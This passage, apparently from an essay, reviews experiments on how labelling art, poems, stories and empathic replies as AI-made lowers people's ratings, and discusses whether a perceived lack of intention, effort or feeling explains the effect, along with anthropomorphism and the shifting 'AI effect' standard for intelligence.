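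The label hardly changed how much people liked the pictures, but it clearly affected how profound and valuable they seemed. De Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, which combines the results of many such experiments, also found a moderate effect on judgements of meaning and smaller effects on perception and emotion. The effect varied with people's age and the style of the art.

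Porter and Machery (2024) ran a similar test with poems, some by ChatGPT and some by famous poets. According to a press release from Nature Asia, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. People who believed a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 of the qualities than people who believed it was by a person, regardless of who actually wrote it. People who knew nothing about who wrote the poems preferred the AI ones.

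That preference does not show that the AI poems were better. Porter and Machery suggest that readers found them easier to understand, and Davis (2024) judges them harshly in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. The label effect is easier to interpret because it appeared whether AI or a poet had written the poem.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, 16 on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Readers gave ratings that were 6.2 percent lower on average when they believed AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. They were just as harsh when they believed a person had used AI as a tool, according to *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). Describing the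 AI as highly capable, or giving it a name and a gender, did not reliably raise ratings.

In a smaller experiment, *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories by Anthropic's Claude and found no reliable effect of the label. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 when the label named a human writer and 4.52 when it named Claude. This doesn't necessarily contradict the larger project, because the drop of about 4 percent is close to the average found there, and an experiment of this size could easily miss so small an effect. Stories with no label got the lowest ratings, averaging 4.37, which is hard to explain if readers normally assume a human author and mark a story down only when they learn that it didn't have one.

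The design of an experiment may also affect its results. Each of Todasco and Cesare's participants saw one story, while everyone in Bellaiche and colleagues' experiment saw pictures with both labels. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, found that people think more highly of human creativity when they compare the two kinds of label. Part of the gap in experiments that show both labels may therefore come from higher ratings for work labelled as human.

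Together, the experiments suggest that an AI label usually lowers ratings slightly, and lowers them more when people judge meaning or price. An effect of this size could tip a close judgement, but it could hardly explain by itself why someone dismisses work they would otherwise admire as mere imitation.

### Whether missing intention is the reason

Ted Chiang argues that AI doesn't make art, citing its lack of intention, but ordinary readers may rate AI work lower for other reasons. The label "AI-created" can suggest that the work took no effort, that nobody felt anything while making it, or that an artist lost a commission. Researchers have to measure or change each of these beliefs separately to find out which one lowers the ratings.

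Researchers have studied effort most closely. Todasco and Cesare asked participants how long the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes when the story was labeled as human-written and 6 minutes when it was labeled as AI-written. Within the AI group, people who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more (a correlation of 0.37), but they may have guessed a longer time because they had enjoyed it. The AI label reduced the estimated time by a factor of about 23 and barely changed average enjoyment, so the estimated time can't affect enjoyment very much.

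To explore more possible reasons, Raj and colleagues ran an experiment, described in the study's *Online Appendix*, in which 2,753 people also rated how human, authentic and meaningful a piece of writing seemed, how strongly it affected them and how much effort it had taken. Each of these five ratings could statistically account for the whole effect of the label, so the analysis cannot identify one of them as the cause. Dolan reports that authenticity best explained the lower ratings across all the experiments. A reader might call a story inauthentic because nobody meant it or because nobody had lived through anything like it.

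Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, tried to change 60 participants' beliefs about effort by telling them that a company had spent four years and 500 million yuan on a program called SuperPainter, which took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture. Participants rated its supposed pictures as more creative and refined than those of an ordinary AI program, though they did not like them more, and they still rated supposedly human pictures highest. This supports the idea that effort matters, but the story also made SuperPainter sound like a better program, so participants may have expected better pictures from it regardless of effort.

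None of these measures is specifically about intention, and there is little direct evidence on it. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) collected readers' explanations, and 103 responses mentioned a lack of human effort or agency. One reader, who had learned that AI produced about 30 percent of a text, felt that "the author's own intention came through a bit less". But people are sometimes wrong about why they reacted as they did.

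Dolese (2026) gives intention a larger role in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, arguing that people value a work of art by working out how someone's intention led through a creative process to the finished object. Dolese argues that people cannot do this for AI art, so they value it less even when they find it beautiful. The theory fits the large effects on profundity and price, but so do theories based on effort or authenticity.

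In *Traces of Intentionality*, Straffon, Perea‐García and colleagues (2025) measured perceived intention directly, using paintings by chimpanzees instead of AI. They showed 95 people 20 abstract paintings, half by chimpanzees and half by people without art training, and asked how far they agreed that "the artist intended to create a work of art". The human paintings scored about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale.

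People also preferred paintings that looked balanced and organised, but perceived intention statistically accounted for only about 23 percent of that preference (2.51 of 10.83 points). Impressions of intention were also easy to change. When the researchers digitally evened out the colours and slightly blurred the images, both kinds of painting looked more intentional, especially those by chimpanzees.

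*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* describes another experiment, in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) led participants to believe that a chatbot had a caring motive, a manipulative one or none. Those who expected a caring motive found the chatbot more trustworthy and empathetic. That result may reflect a preference for kindness. The experiment would show that having any motive improves people's opinion only if participants also rated the manipulative chatbot above the one with no motive.

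A cleaner test would show two groups the same poem and tell both that a woman spent an afternoon on it. One group would hear that she chose every word, and the other that she drew the words from a hat. Because the author and the time spent would be the same, a difference in ratings would be much better evidence that intention matters.

### Minds that plan and minds that feel

People might also dismiss AI work because they think AI feels nothing. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) separated beliefs about feeling from beliefs about planning. More than 2,000 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, by judging which of two was more capable of something, such as feeling pain. The survey covered 18 capacities, but most of the differences in people's answers followed two dimensions:

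- **Experience** includes hunger, pain, fear and joy.
- **Agency**, in their sense, includes self-control, memory, planning and thought.

Respondents saw adults as having a great deal of both agency and experience. They saw the baby as having much experience but little agency, and God as having much agency but little experience. They gave the robot some agency and almost no experience.

Intention, like planning, is part of agency. If people rate AI work lower mainly because they believe it lacks intention, we would expect lower ratings wherever the work seems to need planning. If they do so because they believe it lacks feeling, we would expect an AI label to matter most in work where feeling matters.

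Two findings suggest that people care whether there is feeling behind a reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, of AI-written replies to people's emotional situations. Some of the replies were labelled as human, and participants found these more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's emotions and caring about them. Participants also found a reply less empathic when they suspected that a human had used AI to write it.

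The other finding comes from a test of scientific ideas, where feeling matters little. Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked 102 participants to rate possible uses for new materials, such as preserving flowers in a clear, waterproof resin. Labels giving the source of the ideas made no detectable difference to how novel or useful they seemed. The usefulness ratings were about five times as likely if the labels had no effect as if they had one, but the novelty ratings were less than twice as likely. Only about half of the participants saw labels, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, thinking of a use for a material requires some planning, and people didn't seem to rate the ideas lower because they came from AI.

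### Caring who made something

Someone can reasonably pay less for an AI picture, or care less about a sympathetic message from a chatbot, without thinking that either is badly made. Similarly, a parent may put their child's drawing on the fridge and leave a stranger's better drawing in a drawer without thinking that the child draws better.

Research on empathy suggests that people separate these judgements. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, had 556 people compare AI replies with replies from humans, including trained crisis responders. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which were which. Rubin and colleagues had kept the words the same and changed only the label, whereas this study compared different replies. An AI reply can therefore be rated lower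 because of its label and still be rated higher than a person's reply.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people's choices can differ from their ratings. This choice can make sense, because a person in distress may want another person's time and concern, which a well-written chatbot message does not provide.

Other ratings are harder to defend. Dolan reports that in one of Raj and colleagues' experiments, some of the 3,590 participants judged a text as art and others judged it on qualities such as coherence and logic. Both groups rated it lower when they believed AI had written it. But that belief can't make a text less coherent, so the second group either misjudged the text or used the ratings to express disapproval of AI.

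A work's source can be a good reason to doubt its quality when readers cannot check the work themselves. A reader who knows that chatbots sometimes invent figures should be cautious about a long chatbot report full of them. A 200-word story does not raise this problem, because the reader can see all of it.

These experiments measure liking, quality, creativity and empathy rather than intelligence. A reader could find a story inauthentic and still think that whatever wrote it was clever. To learn whether expecting intention leads people to deny that AI is intelligent, researchers would have to ask about intelligence separately. For instance, they could show people the same solution to a hard problem, labelled as either human or AI work, and ask how much understanding it took.

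### Seeing intention that may not be there

People also see intention where there is none. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Of the 34 students asked only to describe what happened, all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people. Many saw a bully chasing a couple. The students knew they were looking at shapes, so people can describe something as if it had intentions without believing that it does.

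When people talk to a chatbot as if it understands them, it can be hard to tell whether they believe it does. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly picked out key words and turned a user's statements into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. She may have believed it understood her, or she may just have wanted to write about personal matters without her employer reading them.

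In a March 2025 test, people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they judged the real humans to be human, according to Johnson. People who think they are chatting with a person presumably assume that the person means what they say. But because these judges mistook the chatbot for a person, the test does not show how they would have judged it if they had known what it was.

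Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 Americans about ChatGPT. About two-thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some kind of conscious experience, and those who used it more tended to attribute more experience to it. But the survey was mainly about consciousness, and someone could think that a system plans without thinking that it feels.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, question whether there is a fact about agency that people could get wrong. They see agency as something people attribute to one another in social life, rather than a property inside an individual. They cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot saw it as an agent and others did not. They want researchers to ask when people begin to treat AI systems as agents, and who is accountable for what the systems do.

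Studying when people see intention is useful, but it doesn't establish what a system can do. Nearly everyone who watched Heider and Simmel's film described the large triangle as an agent, though the triangle did not choose to chase the others. Similarly, whether an AI system represents a goal doesn't depend on how many of its users regard it as an agent.

### Experts and the moving standard

Experts can change their standards once a machine meets them. AI researchers call this the "AI effect": people regard a task as requiring intelligence until a machine can do it, then decide it never did. Chess is the usual example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he no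 longer believed chess required thought.

This change of mind can be reasonable. People who play chess brilliantly can do many other things, so it was natural to expect the same of a machine that played brilliantly. Hofstadter learned from Deep Blue that searching through enormous numbers of moves was enough to win.

Changing the standard looks more like prejudice when critics cannot name anything the system is still unable to do, or when the new standard would exclude most people. Chen and colleagues make the second complaint about the AI industry. Johnson reports that they think its leaders often base standards on profit and demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which we do not require of individual humans.

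A demand for intention is unusual because a machine cannot meet it simply by solving another problem. The demand cannot be tested unless the people who make it say what evidence of intention they would accept.

Surveys of experts do not settle the matter either. In a survey of 475 people, mostly AI researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The question was about how to build a future system, though the result is sometimes treated as a verdict on whether today's systems are intelligent. A researcher could have answered "unlikely" because of the systems' poor memory, their unreliable reasoning or the cost of computing, without thinking about goals. The survey also came before AI systems settled well-known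 mathematical problems in 2026.

Chen and colleagues suggest that some resistance is emotional. Mikhail Belkin told Johnson that the subject "challenges human exceptionalism", much as Copernicus and Darwin did by removing humans from a special place in the universe and in nature. Chen's group also cites what Alan Turing called the "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be so dreadful that we should hope they can't.

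Zhang, Huang and colleagues had 120 people choose between pairs of pictures, one supposedly by a company's employees and the other by AI. Half of the participants read that the company might use AI to help its artists, and the other half read that it might use AI to replace them. Those who read about replacement chose the AI pictures less often. Fear may have changed how the pictures looked to them, or they may have wanted to protect the artists' jobs, since they believed their choices would help the company decide whether to buy the program.

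Even if fear explains why someone denies that AI is intelligent, the denial could still be true. A passenger may say that an aeroplane's engine sounds wrong because they are afraid of flying, and the engine may still be faulty. People who hold the opposite view can have motives too. Timaite and Castelle point out that companies may benefit from presenting AI systems as agents, because it moves blame away from the people who built them. Either motive is a reason to check the claim carefully, but only examining the system can show whether the claim is true.
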